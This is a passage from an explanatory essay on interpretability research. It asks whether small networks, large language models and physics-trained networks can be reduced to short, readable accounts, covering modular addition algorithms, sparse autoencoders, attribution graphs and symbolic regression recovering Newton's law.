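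"Add the numbers and take the remainder" is an even shorter account that gives the same answers, but it describes only the task, so it would fit any network that had learned to add. The cosine account also describes the computation this network performs. It is incomplete, because 79 units fit the pattern less well and the formula leaves about 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treated exactly how trained networks combine these waves, and why training produces them so reliably, as open questions.

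The account doesn't fit the same network earlier in its training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. After about 1,400 passes through the data, it had memorised these but still did badly on the rest. The circular mechanism developed gradually over the next 8,000 passes, and the memorised answers faded only after that. A penalty on large weights seems to have driven the change, because networks trained without it or something similar never got beyond memorising. The network's size and the simplicity of its task were the same throughout, so neither was enough to produce a mechanism with a short description.

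### One task, several algorithms

Similar networks can learn to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary transformers with versions that had no working attention, the operation that lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each part of its input. Ordinary transformers tended to add angles (the Clock algorithm). Those without working attention also put the numbers on a circle, but then took the point halfway between them. Zhong and colleagues named this previously undescribed method the Pizza algorithm.

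In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies on the same straight line through the centre of the circle as the midpoints of the other pairs that add up to 2, which are 1 and 1, 0 and 2, and 3 and 6. Each possible answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

The method is less reliable when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. On a circle with a radius of 1, the midpoint between 3 and 6 is 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 4 and 5. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had this weakness. When they kept only one of its circles, it got 33% of the answers right. With three circles, which were unreliable for different pairs of numbers, it got 91%. For each circle, a formula for the Pizza algorithm accounted for more than 99%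 of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Many networks learned to add perfectly without using either known algorithm in a recognisable form. Among the one-layer transformers that did so well, only 34% had arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. In other networks, the numbers lay along lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their standard for a circle was strict, and they had deliberately varied the strength of attention, so the proportions might be quite different for more typical networks.

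*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover the variants. If that is right, one short account may describe many networks, but it would have to leave out their differences, such as whether they add angles or take midpoints.

### From networks to Python

Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate such analysis with a method called MIPS. They applied it to recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a row of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next.

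MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs. It then groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label them with whole numbers or bits. For instance, clusters at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 can be labelled 1, 2, 4 and 5, because the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. Finally, MIPS searches for the shortest formula that gives the next label from the current one and the next item in the input list.

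In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. They stood for the four combinations of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. With clearer names for the variables, the program that MIPS produced is essentially this:

```
carry = 0
for a, b in zip(first, second):
    answer.append(a ^ b ^ carry)
    carry = a + b + carry > 1
```

MIPS recovered the ordinary method of adding in columns without using any code written by people. In the recovered program, the symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

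The step that simplifies the weights can make the resulting program much easier to read. With this step, MIPS turned a network that adds the last five numbers in a list into a program that stores those numbers and adds them. When the step was left out, the program had five variables and unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. The two programs do the same thing and are about equally long, but hardly anyone could tell from reading the second one what it computes.

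MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 using only examples of inputs and outputs. It missed 13 that MIPS solved.

Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the definition of each task was a short description of how its network behaved. This was true of all 62 networks. In the 30 failures, a short account therefore existed, but they didn't find it. Some of these failures were on very easy tasks, such as reporting the largest number so far.

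Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Some networks had slightly noisy hidden states, so MIPS got a few labels wrong and couldn't find a formula that fitted all of them, though a person could have guessed it from the same labels. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states, for example to keep track of which number was most common.

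MIPS also failed on running totals modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, but succeeded on modulo 3. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks may also use a few frequencies to do modular addition. Points around a circle don't usually form the regular grid that MIPS looks for, which might explain some of these failures. If so, Nanda and colleagues succeeded partly because they looked for waves.

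### Changing the network so that people can read it

Researchers can make a trained network more readable before interpreting it. In the 1990s, Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev described a pruning method for this in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*. They removed inputs, units and connections one at a time, retraining the network after each step, until every unit had only two or three inputs. They also rounded the weights, ideally to 1 and −1. A person could then name each unit in turn, working forward from the inputs.

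Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, applied the method to US presidential elections from 1860 to 1980. The networks had to predict whether the party in power would win, given the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions about each election. One of the pruned networks amounts to three rules:

- The party in power is governing badly if at least two of these are true: there was a serious contest for its nomination, there is a recession, or the president made no major policy changes.
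- The country is unstable if at least two of these are true: a third party is prominent, there was a serious contest for the nomination, or there is major social unrest.
- The opposition wins if either of these conditions holds.

Another pruned network gave a different set of rules. Together the two sets use seven of the questions, and they agree on only 98 of the 128 possible combinations of answers. For instance, if there was a serious contest for the nomination and major social unrest, but everything else favoured the party in power, the first set predicts its defeat and the second predicts its victory.

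Each set of rules is an exact account of one pruned network, but it might not describe the network before pruning, since repeated retraining may have changed what it computed. The rules may also reveal little about elections, because there were only 31 elections to learn from and quite different rules can fit them. Mirkes considers disagreements between the sets of rules useful, because they show which cases would help to decide between them.

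In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained a decision tree to imitate a network that recognised handwritten digits. At each step, the tree sends an image down one of two branches, and the last branch gives the probabilities of the ten digits. The tree was more accurate than one trained without the network's help, but less accurate than the network. A person can follow the sequence of choices, but each choice is hard to interpret because it depends on a separate weight for every pixel.

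Readability can also be a goal during training. In November 2025, OpenAI described small language models that it had trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the researchers could isolate a small group of units and connections that performed the task. These groups were much smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

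This is more encouraging than pruning image recognisers after training, which did not make them easier to read by Frankle and Bau's measure. But models with so few connections are less capable for their size and inefficient to train and run. The researchers also explained only how their models performed particular tasks, not everything they had learned.

### Proofs that depend on understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) devised a demanding test of whether an explanation is right in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

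The models all seemed to work the same way. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. Given 40, 30, 20 and 10, for example, 40 would receive more than 200,000 times as much attention as 30. The model then copies whichever number gets the most attention.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each proof calculates a bound from a model's weights. Without knowing the mechanism, one would have to test all 16.8 million possible inputs. But the order of the numbers has little effect on these models, and a model that handles certain simpler inputs correctly must also handle the more complicated ones, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The most compact proofs avoid checking even these one by one.

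| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but treat nearly constant quantities as if they varied freely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs need about the same amount of arithmetic, but the first of the two guarantees twice the accuracy because it uses one more fact about the models. In another comparison, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Compact proofs can therefore show whether an explanation is faithful as well as whether it reduces the arithmetic.

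The shorter proofs guarantee an accuracy well below the true one because they have to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to around 10, but a proof that contains no information about the signs has to allow for 100. When errors pass through several steps of a calculation, the gap can grow at each step. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the four tables of weights that determine attention, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

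They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, even a network that only finds the largest of four numbers may be accurate partly for reasons that nobody could state briefly. But their only evidence is a failure to find a compact proof. They suggest giving up guarantees and instead estimating what errors typically do.

Researchers have since developed the method further, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on it. It recommends compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple any explanation of a network's mechanism is. But Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs revealed nothing fundamentally new about the models. They applied the method only to one-layer transformers made up almost entirely of attention, so it isn't clear how well it would work on larger models or harder tasks.

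### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that are surprisingly hard to explain. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained them on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

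*AlgZoo* acknowledges earlier attempts to understand models fully, including the work on modular addition, but argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully explaining slightly complex models and too much into partly explaining enormous ones. It suggests that explaining a model with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become quite easy before anyone can fully explain one with billions.

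ARC's standard is stricter than describing the mechanism in words. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes testing whether researchers can estimate a model's loss without running it on examples, at least as accurately as they could by running it with the same amount of computing. A similar test is possible for accuracy. If a model is right about 95% of the time, running it on 10,000 random lists typically estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who understood the model should be able to get as close from the weights alone, with no more arithmetic than those 10,000 runs would take.

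This standard doesn't require a guarantee, so there is no need to assume the worst about every error. Hilton reports that the standard can still be surprisingly hard to meet. A short verbal account of one of these models might therefore exist and be useful without meeting the standard, and ARC's results don't show that such accounts are impossible.

### What do the successes have in common?

The networks that researchers have explained most fully all perform tasks with a known short solution, such as adding on a clock or finding the largest of four numbers. Researchers chose these tasks because they could tell when they had found the right answer. The successes therefore don't show that the same methods would reveal a short solution nobody already knew. The Pizza algorithm is a partial exception, since it was new to the researchers even though the task was not. For tasks with no known short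 solution, such as recognizing handwritten digits, the readable substitute was less accurate.

A network can remain unexplained, though, even when we know a short program for its task. A short program can find the second-largest number in a list, but many networks that do this have not been explained, and neither have most of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

Small size doesn't explain the successes either. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 160 times as many parameters as the largest model in AlgZoo, but ten numbers are enough to reproduce its answers. A very small network may be harder to read, as Wolfram's smallest grids were, because it has less room to keep its steps separate.

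Modular addition is probably also easier to reduce to a formula because it is so regular. Moving every number one place around the circle leaves the problem essentially the same, so one formula can cover all 113 numbers, and mathematicians already had a theory of waves that fits this regularity. The same approach is harder to apply even to other calculations with remainders. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some of these have no known formula for researchers to look for, and instead measures how strongly simple waves appear in the weights.

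These successes are evidence that trained networks aren't always unreadable. But none of the tasks requires a network to store many separate facts, so the successes don't address Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons. We also learn little from them about Go, which has no known short solution.

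## How much of a large language model has been put into words?

Nobody has reduced a large language model to a formula or a short program. Researchers have mostly pursued the more modest goal of naming the parts of a model's internal activity and working out how they influence each other.

Most of a network's units are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so there aren't enough for each concept to have its own. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's activity that represent concepts.

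### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among those numbers. A list of a few thousand numbers has room for far more than a few thousand nearly perpendicular directions, so many features, each with its own direction, can share the same numbers with little interference if only a few are active at once.

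A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that searches for such directions. It tries to rebuild the activity, x, as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Strengths can't be negative, and most are zero. If every direction has length 1, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

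|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ.

Suppose the activity is just two numbers, which are 3 and 4 on some token. Two features that point along the axes can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it exactly, with a strength of 5. This lowers the penalty, so training will tend to give the pattern its own feature if it comes up often.

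The autoencoder's features come without labels, so people or other language models look at the text on which a feature is most active and propose a label. They can then test the label by turning the feature up or down and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. One feature responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. They also gave the model the words "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the features that made it prefer "sad" to "happy" as the next word. The two most influential were a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

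### Coverage and its limits

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of features, all on the layer halfway through the model. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The figures in the last column of the table are based on an assumed label length of 100 characters for each live feature.

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Features for San Francisco | Pages of labels |
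|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 34,000 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2 | 91,000 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 11 | 400,000 |

On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity.

Even the largest dictionary had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their test could have missed some. They took the five features most active after each name, had the model describe them, and asked a person whether any description singled out that borough.

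Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the training text. Chemical elements, cities, animals and foods that were mentioned often almost always had one, and those mentioned rarely usually didn't. In a dictionary with N live features, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if it made up slightly less than one in N words. Templeton and colleagues therefore expect that isolating a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. Labels for that many features would fill 33 million pages.

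This measures part of the long tail that Lillicrap and Kording described. But the information may be present even when a feature is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that two features, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state, would together identify New York City. If models combine features in this way, a fairly small set of reusable parts could cover a very large number of concepts, and the number of features in a dictionary would be a poor guide to the length of the shortest possible account.

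A more important test is how well the model works when the dictionary replaces its real activity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Such a model is still quite capable, so the dictionary captured a great deal. But it lost roughly what the other nine-tenths of the computing power had added, which presumably includes many of the rarer and subtler things GPT-4 knew.

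*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that the leftover activity consists only of features too rare for today's dictionaries. Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, and part of the leftover seemed to contain few undiscovered features. If so, some of what a model represents may not take the form that sparse autoencoders are designed to find, and making them bigger won't capture it.

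### Why more features can make a worse account

In the example with two numbers, the third feature lowered the penalty without improving the reconstruction. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every training input. Each input would then need only one feature, but the dictionary would just be a list of inputs.

Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, warn that rewarding only accuracy and sparsity leads to extremely wide dictionaries. They propose treating a sparse autoencoder as a way to compress activity, and scoring it by description length. Every active feature then adds to the description length, because identifying it takes bits, and it takes more bits when there are more features to choose from.

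Picking one feature out of about a million takes 20 bits, and picking one out of 34 million takes 25. If a token needs 200 features from the smaller dictionary, identifying them takes about 4,000 bits. The larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if the same token needs fewer than 160 of its features. These figures leave out the strengths of the features and the size of the dictionary itself, which a human reader would have to learn.

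Ayonrinde and Pearce tried their method on a standard set of handwritten digits. The best features stood for sizeable line segments. A dictionary of whole digits memorised from the data can describe an image with very few features but needs a great many entries, while a dictionary of tiny fragments is smaller but needs many features for each image. Line segments are also roughly what a person would use to explain how to draw a 7, so here the shortest account was fairly readable. We can't assume the same is true of language.

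They also require that people can understand each feature separately. Otherwise the dictionary's labels would be of little use, because a reader might also have to learn what each pair of features means, and a thousand features form about 500,000 pairs.

By this standard, the eleven features for San Francisco improve on a single feature only if the model treats the eleven things differently in ways that affect its output. Otherwise, they just make the account longer.

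### Tracing the causes of one answer

A dictionary lists parts, but an explanation also has to show how they affect each other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the model's next word.

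They first trained a replacement, with 30 million features spread across all the layers, for the parts of the model that process each token separately. They kept the model's own attention, which moves information between tokens, as it was for that prompt. The replacement's activity never quite matched the original's, so they added "error nodes" to make up the difference at every step. They then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to each later one, deleted the connections that hardly affected the output, and grouped similar features by hand.

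One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so "it works out the state, then the capital" is right but omits that connection.

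The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism, and a faithful description seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Many of the features in a graph are dull but necessary, such as one that records that the prompt is about numbers.

A trained reader usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph. Someone who spent 2,000 hours a year on this could read between 1,000 and 2,000 graphs, each covering one word of output. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to automate the grouping. In its simplified graphs for two questions about capitals, which are among the easiest cases, an average of 53% of the influence on the answer passed entirely through labelled features. The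 score was 83% when partly explained steps also received credit.

Separate graphs could add up to a short account only if the same parts recurred across them. There is some evidence that they do. Lindsey and colleagues found that some mechanisms worked the same way in several languages, and that features for adding numbers were also active in quite different contexts that called for addition. They think their method underestimates this reuse, because a dictionary may split one part of the mechanism into several features that look unrelated. But nobody has shown how many different parts would remain after merging the duplicates.

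### How do language models add?

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a short account because the rule is simple, and the ten-number formula for modular addition shows that a network can follow something equally simple. Two groups have studied ordinary arithmetic in much larger language models, and they describe how the models do it very differently.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that models relied on many units for arithmetic, each following a narrow rule of thumb. One unit might be active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the probability of every number in that range. Another might do the same for answers that end in 8. Each is nearly useless alone, but together they can identify the answer. The first leaves 31 candidates, the second reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and a third that favours numbers below 165 leaves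 only 158.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 along a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argued that the models add by rotating these circles, much as the Clock algorithm does in small networks.

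The second description makes a short account much easier to write, because a few frequencies cover every number. Heuristics have to be listed one by one, unless some rule generates them.

The two descriptions may be compatible. A unit active on one small stretch of the circle that repeats every ten numbers would respond to answers with the same last digit, such as 8. The straight line could similarly produce units that respond to a range. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used separate mechanisms for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size, which fits both accounts. If the heuristics are slices of a regular spiral, a reader needs to know only the spiral and how the model slices it, but the list can't get much shorter if the slices are irregular. Neither group has produced a formula that can replace a language model's arithmetic as completely as the ten numbers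 can replace the small network.

Accounts of other tasks could also turn out longer or shorter. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have seen models use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason, which makes an account longer. They have also found many groups of components that do exactly the same thing, and one description could cover them all. Sometimes other components take over when researchers switch one off, so the usual test of an explanation can fail even when the explanation is right.

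### Splitting up the parameters

Features describe a model's activity on particular inputs, but its parameters hold its knowledge. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the parameters themselves into components. They train the components so that they sum to the original weights, the network needs only a few of them for any one input, and each is as simple as possible.

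A table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains 1 million numbers. The simplest kind of component is a column of 1,000 numbers multiplied by a row of 1,000 numbers, which produces a whole table from only 2,000 numbers. If 50 of these components added up to the original table, they would contain 100,000 numbers, a tenth as many as the table. But some tables take 1,000 components to reproduce exactly. Those components contain 2 million numbers, twice as many as the table, and the method allows even more components.

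The method is attractive because its components have to account for all the weights, whereas a dictionary of features leaves part of the network as unexplained error. Someone still has to work out what each component is for. The language model Goodfire has split up this way is about 400 times smaller than the one Willison runs on a laptop, and the subnetworks Goodfire reports recovering cover only specific behaviours.

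### A small part of the activity is close to words already

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues reported a way to put activity into words that takes less work than training a dictionary and then labelling it. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to output a particular token. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the probability of every token, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They could then rank the tokens at any point in the model's processing and read the top of the list.

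In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, "nine" appeared in the lists for some layers and "seven" in the lists for later ones, though neither word was in the sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activity the J-space, and argue that it works somewhat like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a small selection of information that the brain makes available for speech and reasoning while most processing continues automatically. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of the directions were meaningfully active at once, and that these never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Several of the 25 words often refer to the same idea. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache estimate in their *External commentary on Verbalizable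 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that there are around six coherent ideas in total across the layers.

The readable part affects the model's answers much more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's pattern of activity for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically carried only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced one part of the pattern with the corresponding part from another sport's pattern. Replacing the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest, adjusted to the same strength.

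This also makes older coverage figures hard to interpret. A dictionary that accounts for 65% of the variance could be missing a third of what matters, far more, or hardly anything.

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model uses the J-space for by suppressing the space's strongest directions and giving the model 14 tasks. It could still judge whether a review was positive and pick out an answer from a passage about as well as before. It did much worse at two-step questions, like the one about Dallas, and at analogies, summaries and translation. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written working then served the same purpose as the J-space.

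The results for factual knowledge were mixed. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed. But the model did much worse at trivia questions it had to answer in its own words. So the facts may be stored elsewhere, with the J-space needed only for some ways of using them.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when left to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" in a readout therefore reflects what the model can report about the text, while the knowledge of how to write Spanish is elsewhere in the model.

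The readouts also have gaps. They consist of single tokens, so the method has no entry for a concept that takes two words. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Neel Nanda led the study of modular addition and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work. He reproduced the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In his part of the same commentary, he says he is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in this kind of space, but not that every detail Gurnee and colleagues claim about it is correct. He expects the method to miss some concepts and to report others that aren't there.

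The J-space is useful for finding out what a model is working on at a given moment, but even a complete record of its contents would leave out the knowledge the model used to produce them.

### Should anyone try to explain a whole model?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should stop trying to reverse engineer models from the bottom up. They say the field has produced little of practical value despite years of work and investment, and that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They would like researchers to study models the way scientists study other complex systems, such as the weather, where they look for large-scale patterns instead of tracking every molecule.

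This argument is close to Lillicrap and Kording's and has the same weakness, since a large file doesn't rule out a short account. The complaint about results is harder to dismiss, because satisfying explanations for a quarter of selected prompts were among the best results in 2025.

Nanda and his colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion later that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had worked on sparse autoencoders themselves and found that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. They now recommend starting with a concrete problem, trying the simplest methods first, and judging every method by whether it helps. Nanda judges the J-space the same way. He doesn't mind much that it is incomplete, since hardly any existing method reliably catches everything important. He wants to know whether it gives auditors useful ideas to check.

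Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's features, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing. He thinks the field has made steady progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations, and cites the models OpenAI trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. ARC also still aims for complete explanations, starting with the tiny networks in *AlgZoo*.

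Lindsey and colleagues defend bottom-up work on different grounds. They argue that simple methods are often enough to test a hypothesis about how a model works, but that bottom-up work can suggest hypotheses researchers don't already have. For example, they expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write rhyming couplets by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme at the end. Instead, they found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended in "rabbit", and suppressing them made it write a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like this in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't claim that their method will ever explain a whole model, and they expect other methods to replace it.

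Most of this dispute is about how researchers should spend their time. A team that only wants to catch a model lying doesn't need a complete account, so its decision not to look for one is weak evidence that none exists. A record of how quickly coverage has grown would be better evidence, but there isn't one. The 2024 studies measured variance and counted boroughs, the 2025 study counted prompts that gave satisfying insight, and the 2026 study counted active words. Nobody has put these on a common scale, for instance by repeatedly measuring how well a model performs when it runs only on the parts people have explained.

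## Have networks trained on scientific data given back laws or concepts?

Nobody knows whether language follows a short set of laws, so a failure to find one in a language model is hard to interpret. Planets do follow a short law, so if a network has learned to predict their motion, we can check whether that law can be recovered from the network.

### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Symbolic regression often works a little like natural selection. A program generates random formulas, keeps the ones that fit the data well without being too long, then alters and combines them to make new ones. This is practical for a few variables, but the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations. A direct search for a formula that links the positions and masses of many bodies to their motion would take far too long.

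Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to break the search into smaller pieces. One part of the network takes two bodies and returns a short list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up each body's messages, and a second part turns the total into the body's acceleration. Both parts start with random parameters, but they are arranged to match Newton's mechanics, in which bodies exert forces on each other in pairs, the forces on a body add up, and the total determines its acceleration.

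They train the whole network on examples of the motion, then apply symbolic regression to each part separately. Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for each of two parts. Searching for both at once would mean trying a billion billion pairs, whereas searching separately means trying two billion formulas. Finally, they replace the parts with the formulas and refit the constants to the original data.

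One way to choose between a short formula and a more accurate one is to measure how much the natural logarithm of the error falls for each unit of added complexity. Halving the error with one added unit scores 0.69, while cutting it by a tenth with five added units scores 0.02.

The messages may not resemble forces. In a two-dimensional simulation of gravity, the true forces explained less than 1% of the variation in the main message numbers when each message could contain 100 numbers. When Cranmer and colleagues allowed only two numbers per message, the figure rose to 99.3%. A penalty on large messages worked almost as well for gravity but failed completely for electrically charged particles.

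For gravity in three dimensions, one of the formulas they recovered was

(0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) m / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two bodies along two axes, r is the total distance, and m is the mass of the other body. The top of the fraction grows in proportion to distance, so the whole expression falls off with the square of the distance, as gravity does. It gives the pull along one slanted direction. The body's own mass is missing, presumably because it cancels out when the network calculates acceleration.

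### A formula nobody had written down

Cranmer and colleagues knew these force laws in advance because they had programmed the simulations. They also tried a problem with no known exact formula. Dark matter, which makes up most of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. Using a simulation with 215,854 halos, they trained a network to predict how dense the matter around each halo is from the properties of the halos nearby. Symbolic regression then gave this formula for the excess density:

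C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e is the sum over neighbours of (C₄ + m) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, m is a neighbour's mass, r is the distance between them, and the seven Cs are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a neighbour counts for more the heavier and closer it is. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula of the kind a cosmologist might design by hand. The simpler formula had only three constants and added up the mass within a fixed distance, so it wasn't a very strong baseline.

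They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos and got a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on the halos used for training | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on familiar halos, so it left out something useful that the network had learned. On unfamiliar halos, its error was 37% lower. The falling ball showed the same pattern. However, the formula describes a simulation rather than observations of the sky, and Cranmer and colleagues left most of its physical interpretation for later.

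### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a network on 30 years of motion at half-hour intervals and kept three further years for testing. They gave each body one adjustable number to play the role of its mass and fitted these numbers in training along with the other parameters, without supplying any known masses.

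Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The masses were off by an average of 9.1%. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the error to 1.6%. The formula predicted later orbits more accurately than the network it came from. With the refitted masses, it was as accurate as Newton's law with the correct masses.

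The remaining errors in the masses make physical sense. A planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its own motion, so we can only measure it by its pull on something else. The network poorly estimated the masses of bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

This is an impressive result, but Lemos and colleagues had already built in a large part of mechanics:

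- Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the effects add up.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass, which is Newton's second law.
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, which is his third law.
- Only relative positions matter. Random rotations of the training data also encouraged the network to treat every direction alike.
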